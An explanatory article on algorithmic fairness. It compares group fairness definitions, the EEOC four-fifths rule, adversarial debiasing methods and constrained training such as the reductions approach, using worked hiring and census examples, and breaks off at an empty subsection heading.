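# Adversarial debiasing, fairness constraints and bias-detection tools: how each works and where they disagree

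## Groups, errors and the competing definitions of a fair model

Algorithmic fairness is the branch of machine learning that studies how predictive models treat different groups of people. A machine-learning model is a program that gets its rules from examples. For instance, a training procedure can use records of past borrowers and whether they repaid, adjusting the numbers inside the model until its predictions fit those records. Lenders, employers and courts use such models to score or rank people. A model can reject women more often than men, or make more mistakes about one race than another, even if nobody intended it. The characteristic that defines the groups, such as sex or race, is called the protected attribute.

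Three kinds of technique address this problem. Adversarial debiasing trains the model against a second model, the adversary, whose task is to predict each person's group from the first model's output. Fairness constraints set an explicit limit on how far the groups may differ. Bias-detection tools measure the differences without changing the model. All three require first choosing what should be equal between the groups. Researchers have proposed several definitions, and a model can satisfy one while failing another.

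### From data to a decision

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) studies a hiring system that has the usual stages. Job applicants play 12 or 16 short online games, run by the vendor pymetrics, that are meant to measure traits such as risk-taking and processing speed. These measurements are the features, the inputs the model uses to predict. Training also requires labels, the "right answers" attached to past examples. For each job, the vendor uses at least 50 current employees in that role as positive examples and random profiles from its database as negative ones. The model then gives each new applicant a score between 0 and 1, which a threshold of 0.5 turns into a recommendation. Applicants above it go forward, and the employer is unlikely to look further at those below it. On average, 41.8% of applications fall below the threshold.

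Two of these steps, setting the threshold and choosing the label, involve more judgment than they seem to. Raising the threshold keeps out more unqualified people but also more qualified ones, so the threshold determines which kind of mistake is more common. The label is only a proxy for what matters. At pymetrics, a positive label means that somebody already holds the job, which doesn't mean that they do it well. Similarly, Barr, Erdelyi and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Review of Fairness and a Practical Guide to Selecting Context-Appropriate Fairness* that the labels in models that predict reoffending record reports, arrests or convictions, and that the police arrest different groups at different rates. In the definitions below, a "qualified" person is someone with a positive label.

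The three families act at different points along this line. Detection tools work at either end, on the training data or on the decisions of a finished model. Adversarial debiasing happens during training. *Mitigating Unwanted Biases with Adversarial Learning* (Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell, 2018) feeds the model's output to the adversary at every step and adjusts the model's weights to make the adversary's predictions worse. Constraints can be applied during or after training. *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues, 2018) builds them into training, while *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) leaves the trained model as it is and adjusts its decisions afterwards, for instance with a different threshold for each group. Researchers call altering the data before training pre-processing, work during training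 in-processing, and work on finished decisions post-processing. Adjusting decisions afterwards requires knowing each applicant's group at the moment of decision. Agarwal and colleagues note that this information may not be available then, and their own method needs it only during training.

### Why deleting the protected attribute is not enough

A model trained without the column for race or sex can usually reconstruct it from other features. For this reason, Hardt and colleagues reject removing the column as a remedy, an approach they call "fairness through unawareness." A lender's file may leave out race but include a zip code, which often correlates with race. Features that stand in for the protected attribute are called proxies. Several weak proxies together can identify a group quite well, even if none looks suspicious on its own.

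Zhang and colleagues built a small artificial data set in which the mechanism is easy to follow. A coin flip puts each person in group 0 or group 1; call this number r. Each person also has a hidden quantity v, scattered in a bell curve around r, so that members of group 1 have somewhat more of it on average. The model sees r and a noisy measurement of v, called u. It has to predict a yes-or-no outcome that depends on a second noisy measurement of v. An ordinary model trained on both inputs comes out as roughly

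σ(0.7u + 0.7r),

where σ is a function that squeezes any number into a probability between 0 and 1. This model gives a bonus for belonging to group 1. Deleting r removes the bonus but leaves u, which itself runs higher in group 1, so a gap remains. When the researchers instead trained the model to make its predictions independent of the group, it came out as roughly

σ(0.6u − 0.6r + 0.6).

The weight on r is now negative, so the model subtracts each group's average head start from its members' measurements. The resulting difference, u − r, does not depend on the group. A model without r as an input cannot make that subtraction, so deleting the attribute can remove the information needed to correct for its proxies.

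That puts developers in an awkward position under US discrimination law. Barr and colleagues observe that considering gender in a model counts as disparate treatment (treating people differently because of their group membership), but ignoring it may cause disparate impact (a neutral policy hurting one group more than another).

Proxies can be much harder to spot than a zip code. The pymetrics games contain no names, addresses or other overt demographic information, and the vendor tries to debias each model before use. But Bommasani and colleagues found that the models for some positions selected Black or Asian applicants at rates low enough to fail the standard US test for hiring disparities.

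### Counting the errors

Suppose 1,000 people from group A and 1,000 from group B apply for a job. In A 500 are qualified, in B 300. A model selects 80% of the qualified applicants and 20% of the unqualified ones, in both groups alike. The counts are these:

| | A, selected | A, rejected | B, selected | B, rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qualified | 400 | 100 | 240 | 60 |
| Unqualified | 100 | 400 | 140 | 560 |

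Such a tally of decisions against labels is a confusion matrix, one for each group. Qualified people whom the model selects are true positives (TP), and qualified people whom it rejects are false negatives (FN). Unqualified people whom it selects are false positives (FP), and the unqualified people it rejects are true negatives (TN). Four rates follow from the counts:

- The base rate, (TP + FN) / everyone, is the share of a group that is qualified: 50% in A and 30% in B.
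- The selection rate, (TP + FP) / everyone, is the share that the model selects: 50% in A and 38% in B.
- The true-positive rate, TP / (TP + FN), is a qualified person's chance of selection: 80% in both groups.
- The false-positive rate, FP / (FP + TN), is an unqualified person's chance of selection: 20% in both groups.

The model is also right about 80% of the people in each group, so a check of overall accuracy would find nothing to report.

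### What ought to be equal

In the formulas, G is a person's group, Y is the label (1 for qualified), D is the decision (1 for selected) and S is the score. P(D = 1 | G = A) is the probability that a member of group A is selected; the vertical bar means "given that".

Demographic parity asks for equal selection rates:

P(D = 1 | G = A) = P(D = 1 | G = B).

Demographic parity requires that a person's chance of getting a good, such as a job or loan, not depend on their group. The moral idea is that groups should share these goods in proportion to their numbers, regardless of how their members are labelled in the data. The example fails this test because the two groups' selection rates are 50% and 38%.

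Hardt and colleagues, following earlier work by Cynthia Dwork and others, make two objections to demographic parity. First, it permits carelessness. A firm could pass by selecting the qualified people from one group and the same percentage of the other group at random. This can happen without malice when the training data hold few examples of the second group. Second, demographic parity rules out a perfectly accurate model whenever the base rates differ. In the example, a model that selected exactly the qualified applicants would take 50% of A and 30% of B, a wider gap than the flawed model produces. This second objection depends on how far the label can be trusted. It has force for loans, where the label records whether somebody defaulted. It has much less if "qualified" means "resembles the people we hired before", because a perfect prediction of that label would reproduce whatever was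 wrong with the earlier hiring.

Equalized odds, the alternative that Hardt and colleagues propose, compares like with like. It asks for equal selection chances among the qualified, and separately among the unqualified:

P(D = 1 | Y = y, G = A) = P(D = 1 | Y = y, G = B), for y = 1 and for y = 0.

Equalized odds requires the true-positive and false-positive rates to be the same across groups, so the decision may depend on the group only through the label. The aim is that no group bears more than its share of the model's mistakes. Hardt and colleagues also argue that, because a model cannot offset poor predictions for a minority with good ones for the majority, the burden of uncertainty shifts from the disadvantaged group to the decision maker, who has an incentive to reduce it by collecting better data. The example satisfies equalized odds exactly.

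A weaker version, equal opportunity, drops the condition on the unqualified and keeps

P(D = 1 | Y = 1, G = A) = P(D = 1 | Y = 1, G = B).

Under this definition, people who would repay a loan should have the same chance of getting one, whichever group they come from. This reflects a familiar notion of merit, that those who deserve a good should have equal access to it. The example also satisfies the definition. But it places no requirement on how a model treats people who would default, so a model can meet it while approving loans for such people in only one group.

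Predictive parity turns the question around. It starts from the people whom the model selected and asks how many of them are qualified:

P(Y = 1 | D = 1, G = A) = P(Y = 1 | D = 1, G = B).

Under this definition, selected people should be equally likely to be qualified whichever group they belong to. If they are not, an employer who notices the difference has a reason to discount selected people from the group with the lower rate, which harms the qualified people in that group. In the example, 400 of the 500 people selected from A are qualified (80%), against 240 of the 380 selected from B (63%), so the model fails. Barr and colleagues use a stricter version that also compares the share of rejected people who are unqualified. That share is 80% in A and 90% in B, so the model fails this test too.

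Calibration by group extends the same idea from decisions to scores:

P(Y = 1 | S = s, G = A) = P(Y = 1 | S = s, G = B), for every score s.

Calibration requires that, among people with a given score, the same share turn out to be qualified in every group. Barr and colleagues also require the share to equal the score itself, so that among people assigned a 70% risk of reoffending, 70% reoffend. The aim is for a judge or loan officer to be able to interpret a score without knowing the person's race. If the model in the example produced only two scores, "high" for those it selects and "low" for the rest, a high score would mean an 80% chance of being qualified in A and 63% in B, so calibration would fail along with predictive parity.

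The same model is therefore fair by equalized odds but unfair by demographic parity and predictive parity, and all three results are correct. They differ because the groups have different base rates, and the conflict extends well beyond this example.

Researchers use some of these criteria more than others. Barr and colleagues examined 21 papers from January 2023 to March 2024 that measured the fairness of a model. Equal opportunity appeared in 11, demographic parity in 10, equalized odds in eight and calibration in two. They think the first three are popular because they are easy to calculate, and add that it is controversial how well these measures work where base rates are mismeasured. Ease of calculation is a poor reason for a moral choice. None of the papers used an individual criterion, which requires that similar people be treated similarly whatever their group.

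### The four-fifths rule

US employment regulators have long used a looser version of demographic parity. Guidelines that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) and other federal agencies adopted in 1978 define "adverse impact" as a substantially different rate of selection that disadvantages a race, sex or ethnic group. Under the text still in force (EEOC, 2024), agencies generally treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. The four-fifths calculation remains widely used, but the guidelines' legal standing is now in dispute. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) has called the interpretation of civil-rights law behind them unconstitutional, and the EEOC plans to rescind them, according to National Law Review's *The EEOC’s Regulatory Agenda* (2026).

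The calculation takes four steps, which EEOC's *Uniform Employee Selection Guidelines Interpretation and Clarification (Questions and Answers)* sets out. Compute each group's selection rate, find the highest, divide every other rate by it, and see whether any result falls below 0.8. The result of the division is the impact ratio:

impact ratio = selection rate of the group / selection rate of the most-selected group.

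If an employer hires 60% of white applicants, 51% of Black, 48% of Hispanic and 45% of American Indian applicants, the ratios to the white rate are 0.85, 0.80 and 0.75, and only the last indicates adverse impact. The moral idea, more modest than full parity, is that a large gap calls for an explanation, which the employer can supply by showing that the selection procedure is valid for the job.

In the two-group example the ratio is 38/50, or 0.76, which fails the four-fifths rule. Selecting twenty more people from B would raise it to 0.80. But if all twenty were qualified, the true-positive rate in B would rise to 87%, against 80% in A, and if all were unqualified, the false-positive rate would rise to 23%, against 20%. Any mixture would raise at least one of B's two rates above A's, so the model would pass the four-fifths rule but no longer satisfy equalized odds.

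A ratio alone says nothing about chance. The EEOC gives the case of an employer who hires three of 20 men and one of 10 women. The ratio is 0.67, yet the numbers are too small to support any conclusion. The usual supplement is a test of statistical significance, which asks how easily a gap of the observed size could arise by luck. DCI Consulting (2010) names two as the most common for this purpose, the two-standard-deviation or Z test and Fisher's test. Bommasani and colleagues use the first. With selection rates s₁ and s₂, group sizes n₁ and n₂, and p as the selection rate of the two groups pooled together,

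z = (s₁ − s₂) / √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)].

If z is at least 1.96 in absolute value, chance alone would produce a gap that large less than about 5% of the time. In the example, p is 0.44 and z is about 5.4, so chance is not a plausible explanation. With the same rates but only 100 applicants in each group, z would be about 1.7. The model would still fail the four-fifths rule, but the gap would not be statistically significant.

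Bommasani and colleagues count adverse impact only when a position fails both tests. The guidelines are looser, and a ratio above 0.8 does not always clear an employer. Suppose a ban on hiring people with arrest records disqualifies 10% of Hispanic applicants and 4% of non-Hispanic white applicants nationwide. The selection rates are 90% and 96%, a ratio of 0.94. Hispanic applicants are still two and a half times as likely to be disqualified, and the EEOC treats the rule as having an adverse impact. When nearly everyone is selected, the ratio of selection rates stays close to 1 even if one group is rejected far more often than the other.

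The result also depends on which decisions are counted together. Barr and colleagues retell a case from the University of California, Berkeley, which admitted 44.3% of male applicants and 34.6% of female applicants, an impact ratio of 0.78. Women had applied more often to programmes that rejected most applicants, and within individual programmes the difference was not significant. Pooling had the opposite effect at pymetrics, where Bommasani and colleagues found no racial group below 0.8 across all applications, but some positions failed that threshold when they examined each one separately.

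## Adversarial debiasing: training a model against one that guesses the group

Demographic parity means that a model's output is independent of group membership, so somebody who sees the output can guess a person's group no better than somebody who doesn't. If the output does depend on the group, a good enough guesser can use it to guess better. In adversarial debiasing, the guesser is a second model called the adversary, and training changes the main model, called the predictor, until its output doesn't help the adversary. Because the two models have opposed goals, researchers describe this as a two-player game. Zhang and colleagues took the idea from generative adversarial networks, in which one network makes artificial images and a second is trained to tell them from real ones.

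### One round of the game

Each model has a loss, a number that grows as its predictions get worse. The predictor's loss is L_P and the adversary's is L_A. The gradient of a loss is the direction in which changing the weights increases the loss fastest, so ordinary training moves the weights a small step in the opposite direction.

In each round the predictor computes an output for a batch of examples, and the adversary predicts the group from those outputs. The adversary receives the predicted probability, such as 0.73, and not the yes-or-no decision. A tiny change in the predictor's weights shifts the probability a little but usually leaves the decision as it was, which would give the training procedure no gradient to follow. The adversary's weights then take an ordinary step that lowers L_A. The predictor's weights take a step against a combined direction:

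g − proj_h(g) − αh.

Here g is the gradient of L_P and h is the gradient of L_A, both with respect to the predictor's weights. The projection proj_h(g) is the part of g that lies along h. The developer chooses the positive weight α.

A predictor with two weights shows what each term does. Suppose g = (2, 3), h = (1, 0) and α = 1. The table shows how much a small step changes each loss, in multiples of the step size.

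| Rule | Direction | Change in L_P | Change in L_A |
|---|---|---|---|
| g (ordinary training) | (2, 3) | −13 | −2 |
| g − αh (no projection) | (1, 3) | −11 | −1 |
| g − proj_h(g) (no α term) | (0, 3) | −9 | 0 |
| g − proj_h(g) − αh (full rule) | (−1, 3) | −7 | +1 |

Without the projection, the step still lowers the adversary's loss, so the predictor makes the group easier to guess. Without the α term, the step leaves L_A unchanged in theory. But gradients from small random batches are noisy, and Zhang and colleagues expect that a predictor trained this way would help the adversary anyway. The full rule always raises the adversary's loss, by α times the squared length of h, regardless of the gradient for the prediction task. It also slows progress on that task. In this example, any α above 4.5 would make the predictions worse.

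### The adversary's inputs set the criterion

An adversary that receives only the prediction enforces demographic parity. For equalized odds, the adversary also receives the true label. It can then work out how the groups differ in their base rates, and the predictor can do nothing about that. The predictor can only remove what its output reveals about the group beyond the label. For equal opportunity, the adversary trains only on examples with a positive label. (The definition of equalized odds that Zhang and colleagues print in words conditions on the prediction by mistake. Their formula correctly conditions on the true label.)

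In the hiring example from the previous section, with 1,000 applicants in each group, 500 of the 880 people selected belong to group A, and 620 of the 1,120 rejected belong to group B. An adversary that sees only the decisions can guess "A" for everyone selected and "B" for everyone rejected, and it will be right 56% of the time, against 50% for a coin flip. A second adversary also sees the label, which records whether each applicant is qualified. Among qualified applicants, 62.5% of those selected belong to A, and so do 62.5% of those rejected. Among unqualified applicants, the share is 41.7% in both cases. Once the label is known, the decision gives no further information about the group, so training against the second adversary would not push the model to change its decisions, while training against the first still would.

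The protected attribute can be a number instead of a category. Zhang and colleagues also debiased a model that completes analogies using word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent words. They identified a direction in the embedding space that corresponds to gender. The adversary tried to predict how far the correct answer lay along that direction from the model's answer alone. For "he is to she as doctor is to ...", the original model's closest answers were "nurse", "nanny" and "fiancée". After debiasing, they were "nurse", "obstetrician" and "pediatrician". "Nurse" remained the closest answer because it is the nearest word to "doctor" in that set of embeddings, whether or not gender is taken into account.

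### Where the negative weight comes from

In the toy data set described earlier, r is the group (0 or 1), v is a hidden quantity scattered around r, and u is a noisy measurement of v. The label is positive when a second noisy measurement of v exceeds zero. Adversarial training changed the learned rule from σ(0.7u + 0.7r) to σ(0.6u − 0.6r + 0.6).

Both rules follow from a short calculation. All the scatter in the data has the same size, so a person's measurement and their group membership are equally informative about v. The best estimate is therefore halfway between the measurement and the group's average, at (u + r)/2, which is why ordinary training gives u and r equal weights. An adversary can easily guess the group from this score, because u averages one unit higher in group 1 and the positive weight on r widens the gap.

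The negative weight on r cancels that difference and leaves u − r, the distance between a person's measurement and the average for their group. The best forecast from that distance alone is roughly σ(0.64u − 0.64r + 0.64), very close to the result of the training. The constant is there because the forecast can no longer depend on which group a person belongs to, so it has to use the average of the two groups' starting points.

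For two people with u = 1, the original rule gives the member of group 0 a 67% chance of a positive label and the member of group 1 an 80% chance, and both figures are about right. The debiased rule gives them 77% and 65%, which reverses the true order. Demographic parity has this effect here because the groups' base rates differ (50% and 76%). Whether this is a correction or a distortion depends on whether the labels are trustworthy.

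### The census experiment

The best-known early test used the Adult data set, a long-standing benchmark of US census records. The task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, with sex as the protected attribute. Zhang and colleagues used logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of the inputs into a probability, and aimed for equalized odds.

At first, the models got stuck during training in poor solutions that were often closer to demographic parity than to equalized odds. The researchers fixed this by setting α to √t, where t counts the training steps, so that the adversary's influence grew over time. They also shrank the predictor's step size in proportion to 1/t. The product of α and the step size then falls toward zero, which keeps the adversary's growing influence from destabilizing training.

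Overall accuracy fell from 86.0% to 84.5%, and the error rates changed as follows. The false-negative rate is the share of high earners the model misses.

| | Women, before | Women, after | Men, before | Men, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False-positive rate | 2.5% | 6.5% | 9.2% | 7.0% |
| False-negative rate | 44.9% | 44.6% | 36.7% | 43.5% |

Neither of the remaining gaps is statistically significant, so the method came close to its target. But the debiased model found only two more of the high-earning women in the test data, while missing 222 more of the high-earning men. It also wrongly labelled 193 more women as high earners. The false-negative gap narrowed almost entirely because the model got worse for men, a pattern known as leveling down. Equalized odds allows this because it requires only that the error rates match. The comparison uses one training run with debiasing and one without,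 so it provides little evidence of how reliably the schedule works.

### What the proofs require

Zhang and colleagues support the method with a two-part proof. The first part concerns the end of training. Suppose that L_A is convex in the adversary's weights (bowl-shaped, so any low point is the lowest) and concave in the predictor's weights (dome-shaped), and that some setting of the predictor's weights gives everyone the same output. If both models then converge, meaning that their weights stop changing, the predictor's output does not help the adversary guess the group.

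The second part shows that if the best possible adversary does no better than it would using only each group's overall share, the model's output is independent of the group, which is demographic parity. Otherwise, some outputs would be more common in one group, and an adversary could lower its loss by adjusting its guesses accordingly, which contradicts the assumption. The same argument works for equalized odds if the adversary is also given the true label.

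The logic is sound, but its conditions are hard to meet. The researchers acknowledge in a footnote that neural networks rarely have losses of the required shape. Training may also fail to converge. They describe it as "hard to get right and often touchy", because a bad choice of settings quickly makes it diverge.

The requirement for an optimal adversary matters because a weak one can fail to guess the group even when the model's scores still reveal it. If the adversary can detect only linear relationships, the proof guarantees only that no linear relationship remains. For example, if everyone in one group scores 0.5, while half of the other group scores 0.1 and half scores 0.9, the averages are equal and a linear adversary finds nothing. An employer who selects everyone above 0.8 would still select half of the second group and nobody from the first.

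Last, the adversary must do no better than chance, because decisions that give it only a slight advantage can still select the groups at quite different rates. The usual measure of its performance is log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability it gave the correct group. In the hiring example, an adversary with no information has a log loss of 0.693. The best possible adversary that sees the decisions has a log loss of 0.686, only 1% lower. Yet those decisions select 50% of one group and 38% of the other, which fails the four-fifths rule. A developer who watched only the adversary's loss could easily mistake this model for a fair one, so measuring the selection rates directly is essential.

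### Moving the adversary inside the model

The adversary described so far examines the predictor's final output. In an older line of work, it examines the representation, the internal numbers a model computes from its input before making a prediction. Edwards and Storkey (2015), in *Censoring Representations with an Adversary*, wanted representations that one party could clean of group information and then give to another party for any prediction task. Their system has four networks: an encoder turns the input into the representation, a decoder tries to reconstruct the input from it, a predictor estimates the label, and the adversary estimates the group. The decoder and predictor are needed to keep the representation useful, because an encoder could otherwise defeat any adversary by producing the same numbers for everyone.

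Edwards and Storkey alternate between updating the adversary and updating the other networks. Gradient reversal instead does both in a single pass. It first appeared in *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation* (2014), and Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues developed it further in *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (2015). They wanted a model trained on one kind of data, such as labelled film reviews, to work on another, such as unlabelled book reviews, and were not addressing fairness. They therefore trained the model to use features that did not reveal where a review came from.

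Gradient reversal adds a layer between the representation and the adversary. The layer passes values through unchanged when the network computes its predictions, but multiplies gradients by a negative number, −λ, when they are sent back during training. The adversary therefore trains normally, while the reversed gradients push the layers before the reversal layer in the direction that makes the adversary worse. In the notation above, those earlier layers follow g − λh, the rule without the projection. In the numerical example, λ would have to exceed 2 before a step hurt the adversary.

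In *Data Decisions and Theoretical Implications when Adversarially Learning Fair Representations*, Beutel, Chen and colleagues (2017) applied gradient reversal to the census data and varied which examples the adversary received. Training the adversary only on high earners most improved equal opportunity among high earners, and training it only on low earners most improved the corresponding criterion among low earners. A mixture improved every measure. The balance between the sexes mattered even more. An adversary trained on equal numbers of men and women reduced the gaps much further than one trained on the data's natural mix, which was two-thirds men. The results also varied less from run to run, but accuracy fell more.

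An adversary can only be trained on people whose group is recorded. Majumdar, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Model Prediction Without Using Protected Attribute Information*, point out that most debiasing methods require this information and that privacy or the law may make it unavailable. In the same experiments, Beutel and colleagues found that 500 people with a recorded sex, about 1.5% of the training data, were usually enough for a marked effect on the gaps. This helps where such data are expensive, but not where collecting them is forbidden.

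*Learning Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations* (Madras, Creager and colleagues, 2018) makes the strongest argument for working on the representation. It considers a company that sells data to buyers whose intentions it does not know. Some buyers care only about accuracy, and others might want to discriminate. The paper proves that, whatever the buyer intends, no classifier built on the representation can have a demographic parity gap larger than the best adversary's score. That score is the share of group A the adversary identifies correctly, plus the share of group B it identifies correctly, minus 1.

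For the proof, any classifier can serve as an adversary by guessing "A" for the people it selects and "B" for the rest. In the hiring example, this adversary is right about 50% of A and 62% of B, so it scores 0.50 + 0.62 − 1 = 0.12, exactly the gap between the selection rates. The best adversary does at least as well, so its score is at least as large as the gap. A similar proof covers equalized odds if the adversary also receives the label. Madras and colleagues argue that an adversary on the representation is preferable to one that receives only the predictions and labels, as in Zhang and colleagues' method, because it has more information.

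However, the ceiling applies to the best possible adversary, which training may not find. If the trained adversary is weak, the company will underestimate what a determined buyer could do. Later experiments trained new probes on supposedly clean representations and recovered group information. A full guarantee may also be more than a developer needs. Beutel and colleagues note that removing all group information from the representation is a stronger condition than equalizing the decisions, and may reduce accuracy more. For a single model with a single use, an adversary on the output is the more practical choice.

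### Keeping the game stable

In 2015, Edwards and Storkey identified the central difficulty of this training. If the adversary is too good, the gradients it sends back become too weak to guide the other networks, and if it is too poor, the gradients carry no useful information. The researchers tried pausing the adversary's updates whenever it guessed more than about 90% of the groups correctly, and pausing the other networks' updates when it guessed fewer than about 60%. This sometimes helped. *Adversarial Learned Fair Representations using Dampening and Stacking* (2022) describes an algorithm that dampens the interaction between the adversary and the other networks, and reports that it removes group information and reconstructs the input better than earlier methods. The paper also cautions that a strong adversary may still find group information that a weak one missed.

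In a more recent approach, Cao, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *A Single-Loop Penalty-based Algorithm for Stochastic Minimax Optimization with Nonlinear Coupled Constraints*, add a constraint to the training problem that keeps the adversary's loss below a fixed level, so that the predictor cannot improve merely by beating a weak adversary. They tested this on CelebA, a large set of celebrity photographs, by predicting blond hair with gender as the protected attribute. The table shows averages over three runs.

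| | Accuracy | Demographic parity gap | Equalized odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No debiasing | 96.0% | 0.188 | 0.506 |
| Standard adversarial debiasing | 91.3% | 0.080 | 0.273 |
| With a minimum standard for the adversary | 90.8% | 0.057 | 0.076 |

Standard adversarial debiasing sometimes produced abrupt jumps in both accuracy and the parity gap during training, while the new method changed more smoothly. The improvement in equalized odds is large, but both methods lost about five points of accuracy. For each method, Cao and colleagues reported the moment in training with the smallest parity gap among those with at least 90% accuracy, so someone who let the standard method run to the end might get worse results than the table shows.

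The requirement may also conflict with the goal. The researchers set the limit at 0.65. If that refers to ordinary log loss and the two groups are about equal in size, an adversary with no information would have a loss of 0.69, which is above the limit. The constraint then keeps the training informative by ruling out complete independence. That may be a sensible trade-off, since complete independence is seldom reached anyway, but the method no longer aims at the condition in the proofs.

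### Current uses

Two widely used open-source fairness libraries, AI Fairness 360 and Fairlearn, include adversarial methods. *BiMi Sheets* (Defrance, Bied and colleagues, 2025) found that only readers with advanced knowledge of the field could tell from the documentation whether either implementation guarantees fairness. That is a serious omission, because any guarantee depends on the conditions of the proofs.

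*Mitigating Bias in Concept Bottleneck Models for Fair and Interpretable Image Classification* (Tong, Salaun and colleagues, 2026) combines an adversary with a model that people can inspect. A concept bottleneck model first rates an image on a list of named concepts, such as "a stove" or "a kitchen", and then predicts the activity from those ratings alone. The ratings carry hidden patterns, even though using them alone should in theory hide details that reveal gender. When the researchers deleted the most gendered concepts and retrained the model, fairness did not improve. They think the retrained model passed on gender through the remaining concepts instead.

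An adversary given the model's output did better. Tong and colleagues used 20,792 photographs of people engaged in 200 activities, and measured bias amplification, which is how much more the model's predictions reveal about gender than equally accurate predictions with random errors would. For the best model, which kept only the highest concept ratings for each image, debiasing cut amplification from 7.84% to 6.29% and lowered accuracy from 43.35% to 42.69%. They report a 28% reduction in bias, but that figure matches a comparison with an ordinary network that had neither the concept filter nor the adversary. Adding the adversary cut amplification by about 20% in the best model and 17% in the ordinary network. These are useful reductions for a small loss of accuracy, but most of the amplification remained.

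*FairITR* (Chen, Qian and Chen, 2026) applies adversarial debiasing to rules that choose a treatment for each person, and aims to give every treatment to the same share of each group. The paper tests the method on records of critically ill patients, a marketing campaign and a large stroke trial. Deleting the protected attribute was also unreliable here. For one conventional method, it cut the gap between groups from 0.22 to 0.08 in the stroke data but only from 0.50 to 0.48 in the marketing data, and for another method the gap among the critically ill patients grew. With an adversary on the last hidden layer, the new method had the smallest gap of the methods compared on both medical data sets and the second smallest on the marketing data, with little apparent loss in outcomes. The criterion is open to question in medicine because it ignores whether the groups need the treatments equally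 often.

Chen and colleagues prove that their rule is fair at the global optimum of the game, but they do not rely on training to reach it. They add a second term to the training objective that penalizes any covariance between the group and the model's output, which pulls the groups' average outputs together even if the adversary fails. *Personalized Pricing in Social Networks with Individual and Group Fairness Considerations* (2025) takes the same precaution for a retailer that sets individual prices, because the retailer may break legal rules on group fairness if training does not converge. Its added term penalizes a difference in average price between the groups. Equal averages are a much weaker condition than independence, since prices could still vary far more within one group than the other, but a retailer can check them directly without relying on an adversary.

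## Fairness constraints: learning under an explicit limit on group gaps

An adversary has to discover how the groups differ. A fairness constraint starts from a difference that the developer has already chosen, such as the gap in selection rates, and limits its size. The training problem is then to find the most accurate model among those that respect the limit:

minimize err(h) subject to |P(D = 1 | G = A) − P(D = 1 | G = B)| ≤ ε.

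Here h is the model, err(h) is its share of wrong decisions, and ε is the slack, the largest gap the developer will accept. A slack of 0.05 permits selection rates of 50% and 45% but not 50% and 44%. Equalized odds needs two limits, one on the gap in true-positive rates and one on the gap in false-positive rates.

A developer could instead add a term to the training loss that penalizes the gap, but would then have to guess how heavily to weight it. Cotter, Jiang and colleagues (2018) argue in *Optimization with Non-Differentiable Constraints* that a limit is easier to work with because it has an absolute meaning. A requirement that the model find 80% of the positive cases in India means the same thing whether it is used alone or with a hundred others, while the weights on several penalties can interact in unexpected ways.

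It still matters whether the limit is on a ratio or a difference. Suppose a rule allows each group's false-positive rate to be at most 125% of the overall rate. If the overall rate is 8%, the limit is 10%, and a group at 12% breaks the rule. Raising the overall rate to 10% raises the limit to 12.5%, so the group now meets it, although nobody in the group is better off. Cotter and colleagues warn that training can satisfy ratio limits in this way, and in their experience limits on differences more often give reasonable models.

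### Why selection rates are hard to optimize

A selection rate counts yes-or-no decisions, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. The same problem makes decisions unsuitable as input for an adversary. The limit is also non-convex, so a search can stop at a poor solution even when a better one exists.

Zafar, Valera and colleagues (2015), in *Fairness Constraints*, replace the selection rate with a smoother quantity. They measure each person's signed distance d(x) from the model's decision boundary, which is positive for people the model selects and negative for those it rejects. They then limit the covariance between this distance and group membership z:

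−c ≤ (1/N) Σ (zᵢ − z̄) d(xᵢ) ≤ c.

N is the number of people, z is 1 in one group and 0 in the other, and z̄ is the average of z. For models such as logistic regression, the resulting problem is convex, so standard software can solve it. The method also handles several protected attributes at once and doesn't need them when the model makes decisions.

Although convenient, covariance does not directly measure the gap in selection rates. With two groups, it is proportional to the difference between their average distances, and averages do not determine how many people fall on each side of the boundary. Suppose three members of one group have a distance of +1 and a fourth has −3, while three members of the other have −1 and a fourth has +3. Both averages are zero, so the covariance is zero, but the model selects 75% of one group and 25% of the other. Zafar and colleagues state that equal selection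 rates make the covariance approximately zero in large samples, but that isn't true in general either. Distances of −1 and +1 in one group and −1 and +3 in the other give equal rates and unequal averages. They do acknowledge that their evidence linking a tighter covariance limit to a better impact ratio is only empirical.

The link held on both real data sets, but the gap closed in different ways. On the Adult census data, the constrained models selected more women and fewer men. On records of a bank's marketing campaign, with age as the protected attribute, they closed the gap only by rejecting more people from the better-treated group, because that reduced accuracy less. This is called leveling down, and it is of little use to a bank looking for customers. Zafar and colleagues therefore also offer a version that minimizes the covariance while forbidding the model to reject anyone in the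 better-treated group whom the original model selected. This version loses more accuracy for the same impact ratio.

### Putting a price on the gap

The reduction of Agarwal and colleagues keeps the real selection rates and avoids differentiating them. It turns the constrained problem into a series of ordinary classification problems in which some examples count more than others. The link between the two is a Lagrange multiplier λ, which acts as a price on the gap. If the model currently favors group A, the quantity to minimize is

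err(h) + λ × (selection rate of A − selection rate of B − ε).

At a price of 0.1, closing the gap by one percentage point is worth 0.1 percentage points of extra error.

Because a selection rate is an average over people, the price on the gap becomes a charge on each decision. Suppose the groups are equal in size and there are n people in total. Selecting one more member of A raises that group's rate by 2/n, which at a price of 0.1 costs as much as 0.2 of an error. Selecting one more member of B earns a discount of the same size. The learner receives the following examples:

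| Example | Cost of selecting | Cost of rejecting | Label for training | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, qualified | 0.2 | 1 | qualified | 0.8 |
| A, unqualified | 1.2 | 0 | unqualified | 1.2 |
| B, qualified | −0.2 | 1 | qualified | 1.2 |
| B, unqualified | 0.8 | 0 | unqualified | 0.8 |

Each example's weight is the difference between the losses for the two decisions, and its label is the decision with the smaller loss. Any learning algorithm that accepts weighted examples can use this table, and it needs no information about fairness or groups. If the penalty rate exceeds 0.5, the penalty is larger than the loss from one error and some labels reverse, so the learner trains on examples that label qualified members of A as people to reject.

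### A price of 0.1, worked through

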